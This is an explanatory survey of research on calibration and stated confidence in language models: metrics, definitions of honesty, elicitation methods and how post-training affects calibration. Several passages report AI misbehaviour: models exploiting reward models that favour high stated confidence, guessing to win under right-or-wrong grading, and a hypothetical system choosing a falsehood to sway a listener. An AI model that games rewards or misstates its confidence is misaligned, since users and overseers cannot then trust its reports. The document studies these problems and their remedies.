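# Calibration and verbalized uncertainty in honest AI

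## What calibration is and where it stands in definitions of honesty

Calibration is agreement between how confident a speaker is and how often they are right. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is calibrated if it rains on about thirty of them. Likewise, 80% of the answers a language model gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Verbalized confidence is confidence that the model writes out for its user, as a number ("80%") or in words ("fairly sure"). Language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so a user who cannot check everything needs some other sign of which answers to check. Several researchers defining honest AI therefore count calibration as part of honesty, or as closely related to it, but they differ over what the confidence should match.

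### Measuring calibration

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, give the formal definition. Let p_M be the probability that a model M assigns to its own answer being correct. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

Pr(the answer is correct | p_M = p) = p.

A finite set of answers can't show whether a model is calibrated at every confidence level p, so researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A perfect score is 0.

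Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 50, of which 30 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 percentage points in the first group (90% against 70%) and equals it in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The Brier score needs no bins. For each answer, take the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), square it, and average the results. Lower is better. A right answer at 90% adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one at 90% adds 0.81, so confident errors weigh heavily:

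(35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.245.

That is a poor result. A model that gave 50% to everything would score 0.25.

Unlike calibration, discrimination is about how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here there are 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 700 of them and ties in 1,125, so the AUROC is (700 + 562.5) / 2,275, or about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

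Suppose a second model gives the same 100 answers but states 65% confidence in every one. Since 65 of the 100 are right, its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.2275, better than the first model's. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. This model is perfectly calibrated, but users can't use its confidence to decide which answers to trust, because it reflects only the model's overall accuracy.

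| Confidence the model attaches | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to one half, 60% to the other | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% to every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 70% to one half, 60% to the other | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

The last row shows the first model with its top label corrected from 90% to 70%. Its AUROC is unchanged because it still ranks the answers in the same order. The correction removes the 0.02 that overconfidence had added to its Brier score. The corrected score is 0.0025 lower than the constant model's, and this small difference is due entirely to the model's weak discrimination.

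The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p) and is smallest when q = p. ECE lacks this property, so the model in the last row could replace its 70% and 60% reports with a uniform 65% without worsening its ECE.

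Lin and colleagues found something similar when they trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. They compared it with a baseline that gave every answer the same confidence. On one test set, the baseline's calibration error was 8.5 points and the trained model's was 19.0, though their Brier scores were nearly identical. On another, where GPT-3 was right far more often than on the training questions, the baseline's error rose to 31.1 points, against 16.4 for the trained model, because a constant stays calibrated only while accuracy stays at the level it had when the constant was chosen.

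ECE also depends on the binning. If answers given with 60% confidence and answers given with 80% confidence are both right 70% of the time, and a bin contains equal numbers of each, the errors cancel. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and on multiple-choice questions it counts only the option the model gives the highest probability. These choices affect ECE, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

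### Where a model's probabilities come from

A language model is first trained to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability, called a token probability, to every possible next token. A model that has had only this training is a base model. The standard penalty for bad predictions at this stage is a proper scoring rule, which gives some reason to expect the token probabilities to be calibrated.

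A token probability measures how likely a particular wording is, though, while a user usually wants to know how likely the claim is to be true. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a quiz question, but the model divides probability between them. Lin and colleagues point out that when a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may get a low probability even if the claim is not in doubt.

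Post-training is the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant towards responses that the second model rates highly. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. A response can be rated highly or reach the correct final answer and still express the wrong level of confidence.

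### What the definitions of honesty ask

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an AI system is aligned with human values if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Their first requirement for honesty is accurate information, and their second is calibration, meaning that an assistant should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It should also express its uncertainty without misleading people and be honest about its own abilities and knowledge. Imitating "a seemingly humble and honest expert" is not enough to meet that last requirement.

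The warning about imitation matters because a base model learns from human writing, where hedges reflect what people don't know rather than what the model doesn't know. In an example from Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 outperformed most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. A model that copied a modest expert would be underconfident on the security questions and overconfident on the arithmetic.

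Expressing uncertainty "without misleading human users" is hard because it depends on how readers interpret the words. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports interviews with 8 people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151, covering gardening, mathematical and medical queries. Indications of confidence affected how much people trusted a response and how accurate they thought it was. But people understood AI confidence in diverse and ambiguous ways, and in the experiment the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the response was correct. A perfectly calibrated confidence of 80% can still give someone the wrong impression, which none of the measures above would detect.

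Askell and colleagues treat truthfulness and honesty together, but Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) separate them in *Truthful AI*. They call an AI system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. They prefer truthfulness as a public standard because it is unclear what, if anything, present systems believe, and because a rule about belief leaves a loophole. If training rewards both honesty and some false statement, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Since no system is always right, they propose a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

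A model can avoid negligent falsehoods and still be poorly calibrated, so calibration is a further property for evaluators to test. Negligence is judged one statement at a time, and a probability estimate counts as negligent only if it is clearly false. Calibration is a property of many estimates together, so a model that gives 90% wherever 80% would be right is plainly overconfident over a thousand answers, even though hardly any single estimate is clearly false.

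A system could also pass Evans and colleagues' test for negligent falsehoods by sounding unsure of everything. Under their test, a firm probability can be negligently false if it is too high or too low, but tentative wording only ever makes a statement less likely to count as negligent. They expect users' irritation with constant caveats to discourage such hedging. If evaluators can translate the hedges into probabilities, a calibration test would reveal it directly as underconfidence.

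Calibration does not guarantee truthfulness either. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a system assigns 90% to ten statements, of which nine are clearly true and one is clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated, but it could have chosen the false statement for its effect on the listener. Evans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to look for both calibration and truthfulness.

Kadavath and colleagues define honesty more loosely, as an umbrella term for overlapping ideas that include truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness, with no ranking among them. They care about calibration because it overlaps with self-knowledge. A model that gives calibrated answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?" must have some knowledge of what it knows. They also distinguish whether a proposed answer is correct, which is a fact about the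 world, from whether a particular model can answer the question, which is a fact about that model. A single confidence figure can blur this distinction.

Lin and colleagues define honesty entirely in terms of the model's internal states. An honest model can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally, and does not misrepresent any of it. They want this for safety as well as reliability, because such a model could reveal mistaken or malign internal states to people who could act on them. Under this definition, good calibration is at most evidence of honesty, since a model could achieve it by copying a calibrated speaker.

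### What the developers' own documents require

AI companies now publish their own requirements. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like a hard constraint, one of the few absolute prohibitions that no instruction can lift, though it does not formally make it one.

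OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which has included uncertainty since its first version. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented that version, has an entry that reads "Express uncertainty". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a practical rationale, treating expressions of uncertainty as one of several ways to limit the damage from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. An August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

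The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec is dated October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the Spec had been reorganized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This wording requires candour about uncertainty but does not specify how often confident answers must be right. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

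Its rank is less clear than in Anthropic's case. OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, from root, which no developer or user can override, down to guideline, which even context alone can override. The 2025 text describes root rules as mostly prohibitions, aimed at catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and subversion of the hierarchy itself. That list does not include misstated confidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the five values, and Mowshowitz observes that the five often conflict.

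### World, evidence or inner state

A hypothetical case shows how much these requirements can differ. Suppose a model gives a thousand answers of one kind, and 700 are right. A careful reader of the information available to the model would have given each answer an 80% chance of being right, because some of that information was misleading. The model's internal probabilities indicate 60%.

Under a calibration requirement, such as the one in Askell and colleagues, the model should state 70%, the rate at which its answers are correct. Under the negligence standard of Evans and colleagues, a model that stated 80% would have done nothing wrong, because it could not have known better from the evidence it had. Under the definition of Lin and colleagues, the honest figure is 60%, even though it is miscalibrated. Askell and colleagues would ideally have the assistant be honest about its internal state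 too, so their assistant would have two numbers to report, 70% and 60%.

A model is faithful if it states its internal confidence accurately (this sense is unrelated to OpenAI's "faithfulness to human intent"). Faithfulness and calibration do not conflict if the internal confidence is calibrated, because a faithful model will then be right as often as it claims. The two properties need different tests. Anyone with a list of answers, the stated confidences and an answer key can check calibration. Checking faithfulness requires a separate measure of the model's confidence that does not just repeat what the model wrote.

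## Getting a confidence out of a model

Much of the work on getting a confidence out of a language model builds on two papers from 2022. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. Their experiments show how the methods work and where they fail, but the models were far weaker than current ones, so the figures don't indicate how well calibrated current models are.

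### Reading the probability of an answer option

The simplest method needs a multiple-choice question and access to token probabilities. The prompt lists the options as (A), (B) and (C), and the researcher reads off the probability the model assigns to each letter. Because each letter is a single token, the model can't divide its probability among different phrasings of the same answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full.

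When the answer options were labeled with letters, their largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

Calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, also fell sharply. The model chose the new option too rarely, even after seeing 20 solved examples. When every option is a concrete answer, a model only has to compare them, so it can favour (B) because (A) and (C) look worse. To choose "none of the above", it has to judge whether each option is correct. That is closer to what users need, since their questions rarely come with a list of answers.

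### Asking whether a proposed answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues tried having the model judge one answer at a time. The prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. They call the probability the model assigns to "(A)" P(True). When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0% and 100%.

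Models have more difficulty judging answers that they generated themselves. A model's wrong answers are often ones that it rates as plausible, and models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had generated them. Without solved examples from the same task, P(True) was poorly calibrated. It was typically close to 50%, and in arithmetic nearly all answers scored above 50%, including the wrong ones.

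Putting 20 examples from the same task in the prompt improved calibration but did little for discrimination. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them also helped, because disagreement among them is a sign of uncertainty. This second change helped less with computer programs and long mathematical solutions. With both changes, the model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall.

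However, answers can differ without being wrong. In a separate experiment, Kadavath and colleagues measured how much 200 answers to the same question varied. On programming problems, this variation became a worse guide to correctness as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked.

### Predicting success before answering

P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a model's estimate, before it proposes any answer, of how likely it is to answer a question correctly. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels. The method therefore needs an answer key, many samples and access to the model's weights.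 They also tried having the model write its estimate as a percentage, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gains.

The target is a success rate, which is not quite the same as knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked numbers at random.

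They then tested whether P(IK) carried over to tasks outside its training data. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the Brier score.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
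| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over to new tasks better than calibration did. After training on trivia alone, the model did better on arithmetic than on trivia at separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its Brier score on arithmetic was worse because its probabilities were too high or too low overall. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to everything, which resulted in a Brier score of 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving 50%. Broader training helped on every task, though on the word problems, which were in neither training set, it turned a mostly underconfident model into an overconfident one.

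P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training questions had included none. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when the prompt also included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. In the maths problems, correct hints raised P(IK) more than incorrect ones, and hints from other problems lowered it.

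### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. They trained each to predict its own success on trivia, then looked at the questions that only one of them got right.

| Questions | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
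|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions it could answer itself, but only by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. This difference does not prove that either model used private information, because each had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers. An outside observer with that record could also have learned which subjects each model was good at.

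A further experiment addressed this by training both models on both records. A and B then predicted A's success about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.8633 and 0.8631, but B predicted its own success better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.8717 against 0.8460.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested larger models and found that a model has almost no advantage over another model in predicting its own correctness. They trained Llama-3-70B to predict from an MMLU question alone whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to predict Llama's correctness in the same way, was right 78.2% of the time. When the predictor could also see the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately, which Xiao and colleagues attributed to its greater knowledge of the subjects.

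They then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of past answers from eight models, including itself. For answers by Llama-3.1-8B, its predictions had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.219 and 0.807 for P(True) without training. They conclude that estimating confidence is a skill learned from such records and does not rely on introspection.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such tests can hide a real advantage. Models tend to get the same questions right, and in their data, pairs of models agreed in this way on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A predictor that has learned one model's strengths will therefore also predict another's well. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's success from its own internal activations or from another model's. Across all questions,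 a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

On the questions where the models differed, a model's own activations predicted its success better for factual questions, but not for mathematics. The advantage was small. When a 32-billion-parameter model was added to the comparison, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on two of the three factual datasets and less consistent on the third.

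This fits the 2022 result, which also came from trivia questions that only one model got right. Most of the information that predicts a model's success seems to be available to other models, though a small part seems to be private when the model recalls facts. The probes show that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model would use it when asked how sure it is.

### Training a model to write its confidence

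None of these methods has the model express its confidence to the user in its own words. Lin and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to do this, partly because a token probability depends on the wording of an answer as well as on the claim. Adding up the probabilities of all possible phrasings is feasible for a short answer but not for a complex claim.

Questions with several correct answers cause the same problem. If a model is asked to name any prime number below 208, it may spread its probability over dozens of primes. Whichever prime it writes will then have a low token probability, even if the answer is certainly right.

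Lin and colleagues built a test called CalibratedMath from 21 kinds of arithmetic task, which they subdivided by number of digits and number format. For each type of question in the training set, they had GPT-3 answer 100 questions and used its accuracy as the label. If it got 19% of them right, every answer of that type received the label "19%", whether or not it was correct. They acknowledge that this is crude. An easy question such as 10 × 10 could get a low label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications.

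The training set contained about 10,000 examples, all addition or subtraction. Lin and colleagues then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several correct answers. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on the multi-answer questions, so a calibrated model would have to be much more confident on the multi-answer questions.

They compared the written percentages with the token probability of the answer, a fine-tuned version of P(True), and a constant chosen to fit the training set. They measured calibration error in percentage points using MAD, their name for ECE with equal-sized bins.

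| Source of confidence | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multi-answer: Brier | Multiply-divide: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentage | 16.4 | 0.220 | 19.0 | 0.155 |
| Token probability | 33.7 | 0.374 | 9.4 | 0.104 |
| Fine-tuned P(True) | 38.4 | 0.337 | 7.1 | 0.117 |
| Constant | 31.1 | 0.341 | 8.5 | 0.153 |

On multi-answer questions, the written percentages were clearly the best, though still too low. On multiplication and division, they had the worst calibration error of the four methods. The constant did well there because GPT-3's accuracy was close to its accuracy on the training questions.

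Success on multi-answer questions also depended on the training set. When Lin and colleagues trained on multiplication and division instead, the calibration error on multi-answer questions was 40.7, slightly worse than the constant baseline's 39.5. GPT-3 got so few of the training questions right that confidence labels above 50% were rare, and the fine-tuned model appeared to write only percentages it had seen in training.

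Lin and colleagues found evidence that GPT-3 had not just learned to write out its token probabilities. Its written percentages were much better calibrated than those probabilities on multi-answer questions, and on multiplication and division the two methods' errors were only moderately correlated across types of problem.

The other explanation was that GPT-3 had learned a rule of thumb, such as giving low confidence to sums with large numbers. To test this, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It did worse on both test sets than a version of GPT-3 that expressed its confidence in one of five words, from "lowest" to "highest". Replacing those words with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better, so the method did not depend on GPT-3 already understanding words for confidence.

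"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" suggests that when GPT-3 was fine-tuned to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions, it used features it had learned before fine-tuning. The paper reports that 50 examples in the prompt, with no fine-tuning, worked almost as well as fine-tuning on thousands. This is reasonable evidence that the model had learned something richer than digit counts. It does not show that the percentages GPT-3 gave reflected uncertainty about particular answers, because the training labels recorded only how often it got each type of sum right.

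### Comparing the methods on newer models

Current assistants will state a confidence when asked, without special training. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to get a confidence from a single response, testing 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their prompt asked for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedging words where the model was unsure. From each response they took the stated number, the average token probability, and a score for the hedging, which a separate model assigned with the number removed. On average, the hedging score was the best of the three, by roughly 10% in both ECE and AUROC.

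That average owes a lot to weak models. Qwen3-0.6B, which got only 25% of the questions right, had an AUROC of 0.763 for hedging and 0.526 for numbers. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often failed to follow the instructions, that the scoring model gave such responses low confidence, and that many of them were wrong. The hedging score was therefore partly detecting malformed answers. Among stronger models the advantage mostly disappears:

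| Model | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 0.776 | 0.741 |

Tao and colleagues also dropped an average of 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence from them. Their token probability covered the whole response, including the wording of the explanation, so it has the weakness that Lin and colleagues described. Its poor performance is therefore not evidence against using the probability of a single answer letter.

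In a smaller comparison, asking repeatedly worked better than any of the three. Tao and colleagues sampled more answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the original answer as the confidence in that answer. For Qwen3-32B, this gave an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.218 and 0.705 for hedging, but it required ten extra answers per question.

Rankings of this kind also depend on how researchers measure token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four datasets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the prompt under which they measured the answer's token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 with the bare question as the prompt and 0.732 with the original prompt, which had asked for both an answer and a confidence. The same change raised the AUROC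 of token probability from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it did better than token probability only when the prompt was the bare question. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt clearly reversed which method had the better AUROC.

Differences in accuracy can distort comparisons of calibration between models. Kadavath and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both found that larger models were generally better calibrated, but larger models are also more accurate, and overconfident models get a better ECE just by being right more often. If two models always claim 100% confidence and are right 60% and 80% of the time, their ECEs are 0.40 and 0.20, although they express confidence in the same way. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared small and large open models after adjusting for accuracy. The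 ranking reversed in 0% to 53% of cases, depending on the method and the adjustment.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Larger models and more reasoning generally gave better calibration, but newer models were not always better than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester. Several others were reasonably accurate but scored worse than a calibrated baseline that answers at random.

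## What post-training does to calibration, and rewards that preserve it

The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, OpenAI took the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, grouped them into bins, and checked how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model was "highly calibrated", but the post-trained model was much less calibrated on the same questions. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the post-trained model had not simply become worse at exams.

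The plots show the token probabilities of answer letters, so GPT-4 might still have stated sensible confidence percentages if asked. They also compare GPT-4 before and after all of its post-training, so they don't separate the effect of RLHF from the effects of the other steps.

Reinforcement learning may change calibration partly by changing what a token probability means. Suppose a model's evidence gives option A an 80% chance of being right and option B 20%. A model that always writes A will be right 80% of the time, while one that writes A 80% of the time and B otherwise will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A reward for right answers therefore pushes the probability of writing A towards 100%, although A still has only an 80% chance of being right. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar explanation, that reinforcement learning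 concentrates probability on the preferred answer, whereas pretraining matches probabilities to the relative frequencies of possible answers.

### Adjusting the temperature

If RLHF mainly makes probabilities too extreme, it should be possible to correct them afterward. Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's RLHF models looked miscalibrated but became fairly well calibrated on several tests after a single temperature adjustment. Temperature is a number T that flattens or sharpens a set of probabilities. Applying it means raising each probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 95% and 5% become 81% and 19%.

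This adjustment never changes which option is most probable, so it can correct the level of confidence but can't add information. Its success suggests that RLHF had left most of the useful information in these models intact. The adjustment requires access to token probabilities, and choosing T requires some questions with known answers.

Temperature scaling helped GPT-4 less in the tests by Tian and colleagues. They couldn't read its token probabilities, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the confidence estimate. On TruthfulQA, the best temperature reduced the ECE only from 0.445 to 0.334. The sampling may be part of the problem, because if all ten answers agree, the estimate is 100% and no temperature can lower it.

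### Asking for a number

Tian and colleagues also asked five RLHF models to state their confidence, with none of the special training that Lin and colleagues had used. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the sampled probabilities, often with about half the ECE. These are the ECEs on SciQ, a set of science exam questions:

| Model | Agreement among ten answers | One guess with a confidence | Four guesses, each with a confidence |
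|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

With one guess, both Claude models' stated confidence did worse than their sampled probabilities. Asking for four guesses and using only the most confident one helped every model. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help.

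The low ECEs in the last column overstate the benefit of asking for four guesses. Tian and colleagues also computed Brier scores after adjusting each method's temperature, which removes much of the error in the overall level of confidence. GPT-4's adjusted score was worse with four guesses (0.185) than with one (0.165). The extra guesses seem to have made GPT-4 less overconfident without making its confidence more informative. On TruthfulQA, its ECE with four guesses was still 0.198.

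These results compare two ways of measuring confidence in the same post-trained models. They don't show whether RLHF made the models' stated confidence better or worse calibrated, because that requires comparing each model with the same model before RLHF.

### Reward models that favour confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* with two pairs of models, one based on Llama 3 8B and the other on Tulu 2 7B. Both models in each pair had learned to follow instructions from example responses, but only one had then trained on human preferences, so the comparison isolates the effect of preference training, which the GPT-4 plots do not. The models answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread fairly widely before preference training and were mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

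Leng and colleagues traced this overconfidence to the reward model, a separate model that predicts which response people would prefer. They added random confidence scores to pairs of responses that people had already ranked. When two responses were identical except for the score, the reward models consistently favoured the one with high confidence, even if people had rejected that response. An assistant trained with such a reward model can get a higher reward by claiming more confidence, without improving its answer.

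They propose two repairs, neither of which needs an answer key. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on responses people chose and low confidence on responses people rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the stated confidence s, has the reward model score the answer alone (r), and compares that score with a running average of earlier scores (m). The final reward is

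r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward if the answer scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

Both repairs lowered ECE compared with standard RLHF while keeping accuracy similar or better. On grade-school maths problems, for example, the first repair reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But the second repair's formula is not a proper scoring rule. For a given answer, the reward is linear in s, so a model that learned to exploit it fully would report 100% if the answer is likely to score above average and 0% if it isn't, never a value in between such as 70%. Both repairs also depend on what people prefer, which is only a rough guide to what is true.

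### Grading that favours guessing

Replacing human preferences with an answer key doesn't solve the problem, because most answer keys give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, which favours models that guess.

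Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and set the penalty to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure then expects

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

from answering, so it should abstain. At 80%, it expects 0.2 and should answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, the 60% model expects 0.6 from guessing and nothing from abstaining.

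Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. They applied it to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. It reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

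However, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious on its own. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment supports changing how developers compare models, but it did not include training any model under the new grading. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

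Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model whose probabilities match its training text will make some factual errors. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that says "I don't know" instead of inventing those dates has to depart from the base model's calibration, even if every percentage it states is accurate. Preserving a base model's token probabilities is therefore the wrong goal for an assistant. This argument can't explain the GPT-4 plots, though, because "I don't know" was not among the four options.

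### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually uses the same right-or-wrong scoring in its reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) changes that reward with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then writes a confidence q. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty (q − outcome)².

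If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward simplifies to p² − (q − p)². As with the Brier score itself, the best report is q = p. When p is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, and stating 100% gives 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not been trained on.

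| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: ECE | Unfamiliar: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

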